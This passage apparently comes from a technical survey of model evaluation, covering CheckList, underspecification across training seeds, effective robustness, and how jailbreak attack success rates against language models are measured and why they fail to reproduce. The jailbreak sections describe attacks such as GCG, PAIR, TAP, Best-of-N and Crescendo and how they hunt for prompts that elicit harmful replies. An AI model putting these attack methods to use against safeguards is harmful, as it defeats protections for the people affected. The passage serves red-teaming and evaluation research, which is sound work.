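Blur and noise have no direct equivalent in text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted methods from software testing to test models that process text. It introduced CheckList, a method and program for this testing. The tester lists abilities that a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each.

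A minimum functionality test checks simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the model's answer the same. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The table gives an example of each from a test of Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

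| Type of test | Example | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline | Same answer | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a message to an airline | No more positive than before | 34.6% |

The invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so they work on unlabelled text. For the minimum functionality tests, CheckList fills in templates to generate sentences with known answers. For example, a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences.

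Ordinary accuracy predicted some of these results poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had ordinary accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. BERT failed on 84.8% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and RoBERTa failed on 7.2%.

The tester chooses sentences to expose a weakness, so these failure rates don't estimate how often a customer would get a wrong answer. The rates also depend on scoring rules. BERT failed 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data for this task contained only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues had to define neutral themselves. They chose a probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds.

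CheckList also depends on which tests people think of. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults. Two teams may still write different tests, so comparing models requires a shared set, which teams can save and exchange using the program. Researchers later used invariance tests to check large language models by rewording their prompts.

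### Identical training, different results

ImageNet-C and CheckList both score a single trained model. D'Amour and colleagues examined whether that score would stay the same if the model were retrained. They trained the same kind of model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the copies had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test. They then ran the same stress tests on every copy and examined how much the results varied, whether ordinary test scores predicted the variation, and whether it was too systematic to be chance.

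The image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained from scratch, and 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network. All the BiT copies started from one network that Google had pretrained on 300 million pictures, and they differed only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

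| Test | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
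| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

The standard deviation in accuracy between ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Two copies typically differ there by about 2.7 percentage points, so comparing one run of each training method is unreliable, as it is for certified robustness. The copies varied much less under brightness changes and on ObjectNet. BiT, which was pretrained on far more data, also varied between copies, and under reduced contrast it varied more than ResNet-50.

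The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do well on the corrupted pictures, since every confidence interval for the correlation included zero. With groups of only 50 and 30 networks, the experiment could have missed a weak or moderate relationship. On ObjectNet, however, BiT's ordinary accuracy was somewhat predictive, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

### Why the training data leave the result open

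D'Amour and colleagues attribute the variation to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data and the data don't determine which one it produces.

They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Data from the first weeks fit both pairs of values equally well, but the first pair gives a peak at which about 3% of the population is infected at once, and the second a peak of about 40%. If a program fits the model to early data, its arbitrary starting values will determine the forecast.

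A neural network has far more adjustable numbers than the epidemic model, and often more than it has training examples. One copy might recognise a dog mostly by its fur and another mostly by its outline. Both cues work on ordinary photographs, so neither the training data nor the ordinary test favours either cue. Pixelation destroys the fur texture but leaves the outline largely intact, so the first copy would fail much more often than the second on pixelated photographs.

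The same thing happens in simple models trained on real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative from each group of variants. All the models did about equally well on British test data, but their results varied much more on data from people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

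Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of such a conflict, in which a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the labels in the training data, so any copy trained for accuracy on that data would tend to rely on them too. Copies produced by an underspecified training procedure have different flaws, and some may have none. A developer should then be able to rule out the flawed copies without losing ordinary accuracy.

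Preliminary results from one model, which predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, give some support for this. The time of a blood test partly reflects staff routines, which may differ at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions, so the versions depended on hospital routine to different degrees. But a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

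### Cameras, skin types and stereotypes

The other medical tests give weaker evidence than the image tests because they used only ten copies of each model and fewer pictures. One model detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Scores varied more between its copies on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. There were only 287 such pictures, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, and a smaller test alone makes scores vary more. A statistical test that allows for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also estimated risk about equally well for the four familiar camera types but very differently for the new one.

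The second model classifies skin conditions, and D'Amour and colleagues compared its copies separately on each skin type. They tested four skin types for systematic variation, and only one gave a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03). If there were no real effect, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

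For language, they used BERT, which developers first train on general text (pretraining) and then fine-tune for a particular task. They pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times, which gave 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from different copies of the model correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings. The stress test measured whether each copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between a copy's preferences and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some copies therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others that were about equally good at the task.

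In a second task, the models had to identify which person a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found almost as wide a range, 0.31 to 0.55, between different types of model.

In a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models that were more accurate on the ordinary test also tended to be more robust to spelling errors (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43). For most of the other stress tests in this task, the correlation was close to zero.

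D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model and may not hold for other models built and trained the same way. A second team that trains its own copy from the published description may therefore get a different result, even if neither team made a mistake.

### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

Researchers also disagree about how much seeds matter for ordinary accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet networks with 50 seeds each. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.37 to 0.46 percentage points, depending on the network. He rounds this to 0.5, which he says researchers widely consider a significant difference. He thinks the experiment underestimates the effect of the seed, because all runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10 he trained 10,000 small networks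 from scratch, and their accuracies ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

The gap between best and worst grows with the number of seeds, so it exaggerates the typical difference. With a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which is about what Picard found on ImageNet, the best and worst of 50 normally distributed results will be about 0.45 points apart on average. His stronger point is that a researcher who tries many small changes to a model and publishes the best result may only have found a lucky seed.

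Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested whether lucky random seeds give better networks. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each for 64 passes through the training data, and split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, so the lucky seeds had merely suited the particular pictures in the first half.

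To explain this, Jordan compared the results with a simple model in which a network's error on one picture is unrelated to its errors on others. If eᵢ is the share of networks that get picture i wrong, then the variance in accuracy on n pictures should be

(1/n²) × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂) + … + eₙ(1 − eₙ)]

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149, so almost all the variation was noise from the finite test set. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would be 20 times smaller, a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) confirmed the main finding with 10,000 runs per setting of a much faster training method. In those runs, the variance on an unlimited supply of pictures was at least five times smaller than the variance on the test set.

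Jordan's explanation fits D'Amour and colleagues' results for ordinary pictures but not those for pixelated ones. ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures. For an average accuracy of 75.9%, his formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, whichever pictures are hard, and the measured value for ResNet-50 was 0.11. For pixelated pictures, with an average accuracy of 19.7%, the maximum is 0.18 points, but the measured value was 2.4, about 13 times as much.

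D'Amour and colleagues had run a similar check. On the ordinary test, the differences between copies were consistent with randomly scattered errors (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT). On ObjectNet, the differences were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001, respectively).

Errors on shifted data tend to occur together. If a network relies on fine texture, pixelation will make it fail on thousands of pictures at once, and a larger test set will measure that weakness more precisely without reducing it. Jordan reports that his result does not hold when the training and test data differ. Le and Cao found large variation and suspect that seeds can also have real effects in certified robustness.

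Even for ordinary accuracy, Jordan's result applies only to stable training that runs long enough. When training made four passes through the CIFAR-10 training data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while his formula predicted 0.22. He also found real differences between copies of the larger BERT model, the size that D'Amour and colleagues used.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined 85 language-processing papers and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed to make results replicable. He recommends trying several seeds and choosing the best, as developers do with other training settings. This can help with the larger BERT model, but Jordan's evidence suggests it would be useless for well-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Selecting a seed by its stress-test score can find a network that is really better under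 that stress, but it may be no better under another, because the ImageNet corruptions in D'Amour and colleagues' tests showed little correlation with one another.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

Seeds are only one difficulty in comparing models on shifted data. A more accurate model usually does better on both ordinary and shifted pictures, so a better stress-test score may only reflect better ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two:

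effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data expected from a standard model with the same accuracy on unshifted data. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues rescaled both accuracies to make their relationship nearly linear, then fitted a line to the results of 78 standard models.

Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models that match A and B on ordinary pictures typically score 70% and 80% on shifted ones, then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −4. B is still slightly more accurate on shifted pictures, so it is the better choice for a user who expects only those.

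A training method can also raise effective robustness by lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change the method makes to accuracy on shifted data. Adversarially trained networks show why both measures are needed. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on a test that takes a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on this test than the same network without adversarial training.

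Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They distinguish synthetic shifts, such as added noise, from natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. Robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best, so a high score on ImageNet-C, a synthetic benchmark, is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate on photographs from a new camera.

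Most methods for improving robustness gave no benefit on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, and three of the best models gained 1.1 to 2.1 points in effective robustness. More data alone was not enough, since another network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

The choice of reference model can affect natural tests as well. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and scores climb steeply for models just above that level. A single straight line cannot serve as the baseline, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines for models below and above ResNet-50's accuracy.

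All these ImageNet measurements come from models available by 2020, so they don't show how large the gap is for a current model in 2026. A tester can still calculate a new model's effective robustness, but the old baseline may not suit it. Taori and colleagues warn that expected accuracy may depend on factors besides ordinary accuracy, such as the model's design. For a fair comparison, the tester would have to run current standard models on both test sets and refit the line, preferably with several training seeds for each model.

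## Attack success rates for language models, and why they do not reproduce (2023 onwards)

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer one anyway. Since 2023, researchers have mostly measured resistance to jailbreaks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a reply judged harmful.

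Attack success rate (ASR) is harder to measure than an image classifier's accuracy under attack. There is no agreed limit on how far an attack may change a prompt. Replies also lack the known labels that test images have, so a judge has to decide whether each reply is harmful. A judge that mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones can make a model look less robust than it is.

### What the tester has to fix

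Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the ASR of an attack g on a model f, for one harmful behaviour y, as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × [c(f(x₁), y) + c(f(x₂), y) + … + c(f(x_N), y)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the prompts that the attack produces to elicit the behaviour, and f(x) is the model's reply to prompt x. The judge c returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Papers usually report the average over many behaviours.

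This number means little until the tester has fixed:

- The request set, meaning which harmful behaviours the attack tries to elicit.
- The attack budget, in computing steps, queries or money.
- The decoding, meaning how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) and when its reply stops.
- The number of tries per request, and how many of them must succeed.
- The judge, and its definition of success.

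Suppose an attack produces ten prompts for each behaviour, and exactly one of them works. The formula gives an ASR of 10%, but counting a behaviour as elicited if any of its prompts succeeds gives 100%.

### Attacks as measuring instruments

Most of the measurements below use one or more of these attacks:

| Attack | How it looks for a successful prompt | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Sends the request unchanged | Black-box |
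| GCG | Uses the gradient to adjust text added to the request | White-box |
| PAIR | Has a second language model revise the prompt after each reply | Black-box |
| TAP | Has a second language model explore several lines of revision | Black-box |
| Best-of-N | Sends many randomly altered copies of the request | Black-box |
| Crescendo | Spreads the request over several turns of conversation | Black-box |

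The attacks differ greatly in how much compute they need. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per request, while PAIR needs up to 60,000. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average, at a cost of about three US cents. GCG can reach a substantial ASR with far fewer steps than its default, so a comparison at default settings makes it look less efficient than it is. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate.

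Ranking models by robustness takes more than one attack. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found that every attack did badly against at least one model and that no model resisted them all. They also trained a model to resist GCG, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models at the time. The training helped much less against PAIR, just as training image classifiers on FGSM had failed to protect them against PGD.

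GCG and many similar attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement. A defence trained on the same phrases can block these attacks without making the model much safer. A model that would naturally agree in different words also looks more robust than it is. Testers therefore still need adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that such attacks defeated most of the defences they tested.

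### Three attempts at a standard test

Before HarmBench, papers on automated attacks used at least nine different evaluation setups. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the model's reply could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when a program judged replies by looking for certain phrases. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. It has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and keeps 410 for the final test so that developers can tune their methods on the other 100.

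HarmBench also supplies a judge, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the task. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and replies about an unrelated harm, and many earlier judges failed on these. The researchers wanted a judge whose weights anyone can download, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without warning.

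JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 behaviours split evenly across ten categories, which its developers chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Robey, one of the developers, reports attack success rates with Llama 3 70B as the judge, along with the average numbers of queries and tokens each attack used.

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 313 requests. Its developers started from the combined rules of several AI companies to get requests that most companies want their models to refuse. Beyer and colleagues approve of this because some older sets include questions about drugs that are illegal only in certain countries, which a developer may have intended its model to answer. StrongREJECT's judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, and testers often count anything above 0.5 as a success.

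The benchmarks also define success differently. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code would not run, because it is meant to measure whether the model complies, not how capable it is. StrongREJECT's definition is stricter, so a model can have a lower ASR on StrongREJECT than on HarmBench without being more robust.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so none of the three figures measures whether a model is useful. Beyer and colleagues want every test of a defence to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, and to report how many of them the model refuses.

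### Different requests and different code

Even teams that name the same benchmark may use different prompts. The common sets are already small, and Beyer and colleagues found papers that had cut them to 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often explaining the selection poorly or not at all. Using fewer prompts saves the first team computing time, but later teams need more because they have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection to make a fair comparison. The proposed remedy is a small official subset for development, with the full set still required for a paper's main claims.

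The software around the model causes further differences. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 HarmBench prompts, changing one detail at a time. The chat template is the format that separates the user's text from the model's, and the system prompt is the standing instruction given before the conversation.

| Configuration | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's recommended template, strict filter against invalid prompts | 77% |
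| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the attack text | 73% |
| Model weights stored as 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Attack success rates range from 71% to 85% across the five configurations with a system prompt, and a competent researcher might choose any of them. Chance may explain part of this range. If each configuration had a true rate of 77% and its own random sample of 100 prompts, the highest and lowest results would differ by about ten points on average. Using the same prompts for all five should reduce that variation. The drop to 47% without a system prompt is too large to be due to chance, and a team that left out the system prompt by mistake would report a much more robust model.

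An invisible character caused an even larger error in an attack on Llama 2 7B. The model begins each reply with a special token for a blank space, and GCG works badly if the attack program does not account for it. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the token in place and 63% without it. The mistake produces no error message, and the space is usually missing from the displayed reply.

A faulty program can also overstate an attack's success. GCG works on tokens, and it can generate token sequences that no user could produce by typing. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used programs, including HarmBench's, often failed to exclude these sequences. They recommend storing each attack as ordinary text and checking that it still works when sent to the model as a user would send it.

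Commercial models are harder to test, even with careful programming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) excluded them because companies often update or withdraw models without notice, and because sending harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions. Most of the experiments described here therefore use open models released between 2023 and 2025, and their success rates do not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

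### One try or a thousand

Greedy decoding makes a test easier to repeat, but chatbots normally choose among likely tokens at random. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may still give some harmful replies when sampled at random. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several replies under the settings real users get. They also want papers to distinguish attacks that test one finished prompt from attacks that test many prompts or replies until one succeeds.

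For an attacker who can retry, the relevant measure is the any-of-N rate (ASR@N). Measuring it directly for 1,000 tries per request takes a lot of compute, and a simple estimate from fewer tries is too low. Suppose an attack succeeds on a certain request 0.2% of the time. A tester who makes 100 tries has an 82% chance of seeing no successes and estimating the rate as zero. But over 1,000 tries, the attack has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

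Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to allow for such requests. It assumes that the success probability per try differs between requests and follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, averaging over this distribution gives

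ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Try each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the values of α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. Start from the measured ASR@n and extrapolate to N tries.

The formula for the last step no longer needs C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

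If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, it should still fail on 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%, of requests after 1,000 tries, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 84%. With α = 0.2, it would be only 75%, because a smaller α means more requests have a success probability close to zero. One sentence in the paper reverses this relation, but the formula is clear.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted ASR@1000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple estimate. Its largest error among the 12 combinations was about six points.

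The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attack text, had a higher ASR than random text changes after one try. Random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and at 1,000 tries their ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. Two papers that tested the same attacks with different numbers of tries could therefore correctly report opposite rankings.

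### Judges that disagree

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless replies 63% of the time. A model that never gave a harmful reply would then have an ASR@1000 of 63%. SABER does not correct for this, because it predicts how often the judge will report a success rather than how often the model will give a harmful reply.

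Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5,269,564 replies from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The size of the gap varied, so the choice of judge could change rankings. The gap reached 25 points for specific attacks and 24 points across models, and it differed considerably even between four models derived from Mistral 7B. The replies had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate.

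A smaller case with human labels shows how an automated judge can create a gap between two models' scores. Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that the judge rated 274 of o1's replies safe and 247 of Claude's, or 87.5% and 78.9%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the replies, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated Claude's robustness by 11 points and o1's by 4.5. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original paper's overall conclusion because it also used larger internal tests.

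The style of a reply can affect the verdict too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies with human labels from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half harmless, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them. The automated judges were less steady:

| Judge | Accuracy on original replies | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, retold as a story |
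|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% |

There were only 50 harmful replies, so the rise in the HarmBench judge's miss rate from 12% to 36% means 12 more misses. Rewriting replies as bullet points made little difference. When Eiras and colleagues altered replies to mislead the judges, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed all 50 harmful ones. An attack that happens to produce replies in an unusual style could therefore have a low measured ASR because the judge misses its successes.

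### What people found in the flagged replies

Schwinn and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a judge flags harmless replies as harmful. They ran five attacks against four open models on 100 HarmBench requests and used StrongREJECT's judge to flag harmful replies. People then rated 6,642 of the flagged replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more, which include partial compliance, counted as harmful.

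By this standard, 1,437 of the flagged replies were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so the judge was right about only 22% of them. The preprint reverses the percentages, but it also reports that replies became rarer as the rating rose from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pair of attack and model. Guessing would be right half the time, and the judges did little better on average. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. For Llama's replies, the probability that JailJudge, another of the judges, would score a random harmful reply above a random harmless one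 was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The preprint's comparison of these judges to a coin flip applies only to this selection of replies, all of which StrongREJECT had already flagged. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call them all harmful and score exactly 50% on a balanced set, even if it recognised every ordinary refusal. The HarmBench judge was 83% accurate in the tests by Eiras and colleagues, which did not use this filter. This suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on which replies it judges.

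The filter also excluded every harmful reply that StrongREJECT had missed. The labels can therefore show how many of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, but not how many harmful replies it missed.

Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's success rate (ASR) for false alarms by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. An attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 30% has a corrected rate of 27%. It then ranks below an attack with an ASR of 60% and a precision of 70%, which has a corrected rate of 42%. The ranking also changed in the preprint's main example, where Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR and the lowest corrected one. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so it has many chances to get a harmless reply that the judge will flag.

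This correction can only lower an ASR, whereas counting the harmful replies that the judge missed would raise it. It also suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. If a judge's precision is 20% and it flags ten replies to the same request, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if its errors are independent. Errors on similar replies probably aren't, so the true chance may be much lower. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

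Adding more judges was less useful. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which suggests that they share some weaknesses. Schwinn and colleagues offer a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, with an average accuracy of 70%. They chose these requests using the same human labels, so the accuracy may be lower on new replies. A benchmark restricted to such requests could also leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, that are hard for judges to label. For testing new judges, they provide a second set of 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly.

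### Whether imperfect tests are good enough

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own demands. Attacks on language models take so much computing that some university researchers could not run them on larger request sets, and small sets let researchers try more ideas. A large effect is visible even in a small sample. If an attack really succeeds on all 50 requests in a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still starts at 93%. For general knowledge, other researchers found that 100 carefully chosen questions could closely predict a model's score on a test of more than 15,000 questions.

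The argument for using imperfect judges is that language is ambiguous, so no definition of harm will cover every reply. Researchers keep improving the definitions and the judges, and there is no other practical way to assess millions of replies. Image generation also advanced quickly, even though its standard measures disagreed with human opinion.

These arguments are convincing for large effects. Fifty requests are enough to show that a supposedly strong defence fails almost every time, and a person can check all 50 replies in an afternoon, but 50 are too few to show that one defence is five points better than another. The knowledge-test result also depended on careful selection, while many safety papers do not explain how they chose their requests. For new attacks and defences, Beyer and colleagues suggest having people check about 100 of the judge's verdicts, which takes little effort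 compared with running the attacks.

### Ten harmful verdicts instead of one

A language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the judge labels the reply harmful in all k evaluations. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo on five open models, with two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

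Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. For example, PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP, followed by Best-of-N.

The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was zero, so it came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, not from attacks that worked only some of the time. Crescendo's rate under the ten-verdict rule was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at zero. A paper that does not state the judge's temperature therefore omits a setting that can change its result by more than 50 percentage points. Verdicts are more repeatable at a temperature of zero, but they can still be wrong.

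The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the results section describes only ten prompts. The appendix gives the number as 1,000, but the prompts came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful behaviours, so ten seems more likely. Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, but runs on the same prompt are not independent. With eight successes on ten independent prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 44% to 97%.

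The ten-verdict rule also rejects real successes. If a judge classifies a given harmful reply correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. A majority vote among eleven verdicts would almost always be right in this case. Neither rule corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose a similar rule for the search itself, in which an attack keeps a prompt only if it succeeds several times in a row. When the requirement was raised from one success to ten, the share of prompts that later passed the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This is a sensible way to find prompts that another team can reuse, but the all-of-k rate measures repeatability, not the risk from an attacker who may retry.

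Suppose attack A always works on 20% of requests and never on the others, while attack B works half the time on every request. If a request counts as a success only when all ten tries produce harmful replies, A scores 20% and B about 0.1%. If one harmful reply in ten tries is enough, A still scores 20%, but B scores 99.9%. A researcher who needs the same result on every run would choose attack A, but attack B is far more dangerous for a developer whose users can resubmit a request.

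## Why the same input can give different outputs (2024 onwards)

A language model that always chooses its most probable next token can still answer the same prompt differently on a second run. The main cause is that a server handles several users' requests at once, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can change the result slightly, which is occasionally enough to change a token and then everything after it.

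### Rounding and the order of addition

The rounding errors that undermine some proofs of robustness also affect language models. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, for example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Floating-point addition is non-associative, so the result depends on which numbers the computer adds first. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 10²⁰ is so large that adding 0.1 leaves it unchanged, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

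In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Rounding produced 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. A language model adds thousands of numbers at a time, so such differences have many chances to occur. But rounding doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs.

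### Why server load changes the order

The usual explanation was that a GPU's parallel cores each add their part to a shared total when they finish, so the order of addition would depend on which core finished first. In 2023 this was only one of several hypotheses. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers still varied at temperature zero and described the cause as controversial.

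Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual explanation is mostly wrong for the forward pass, the calculation that produces a model's output. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, which add results in the order they arrive and can make a program nondeterministic. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same answer every time.

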